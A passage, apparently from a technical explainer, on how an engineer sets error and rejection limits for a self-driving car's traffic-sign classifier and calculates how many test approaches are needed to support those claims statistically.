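| Rejection | The car slows and prepares to stop if a wrapper estimates an error rate above 1% or the car leaves the approved region. It rejects at most 5% of test approaches in each condition |
| Stability | The car compares labels from at least five positions spread over 30 metres. Disagreement leads to rejection, but agreement doesn't count as proof that the label is right |
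| Attacks | These figures support no claim. A security team tests stickers and other deliberate changes separately |
| Expiry | The claims lapse if engineers retrain the network or the country introduces a new sign design |

The two kinds of error have separate limits because their consequences differ. Without the limit on rejections, a system could avoid accepting any wrong labels by rejecting everything.

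The engineer can work out the amount of test data from the eight error limits. Dividing the permitted 5% by eight leaves 0.625% for each. To show that a failure rate is below p, the engineer then needs n approaches without an error, where

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.00625

This gives 5,073 stop signs and 505 other signs in each condition, or 22,312 approaches in total. Each approach should involve a different sign, chosen at random from those that customers' cars pass in that condition. A test plan that allows one missed stop sign per condition needs about 7,200 stop signs in each, and the engineer has to choose that plan before seeing the results.

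If 1,000 cars each encounter two stop signs a day, a classifier just within these limits would miss about two signs a day in total. The map, the driver or some other part of the system would have to catch them.
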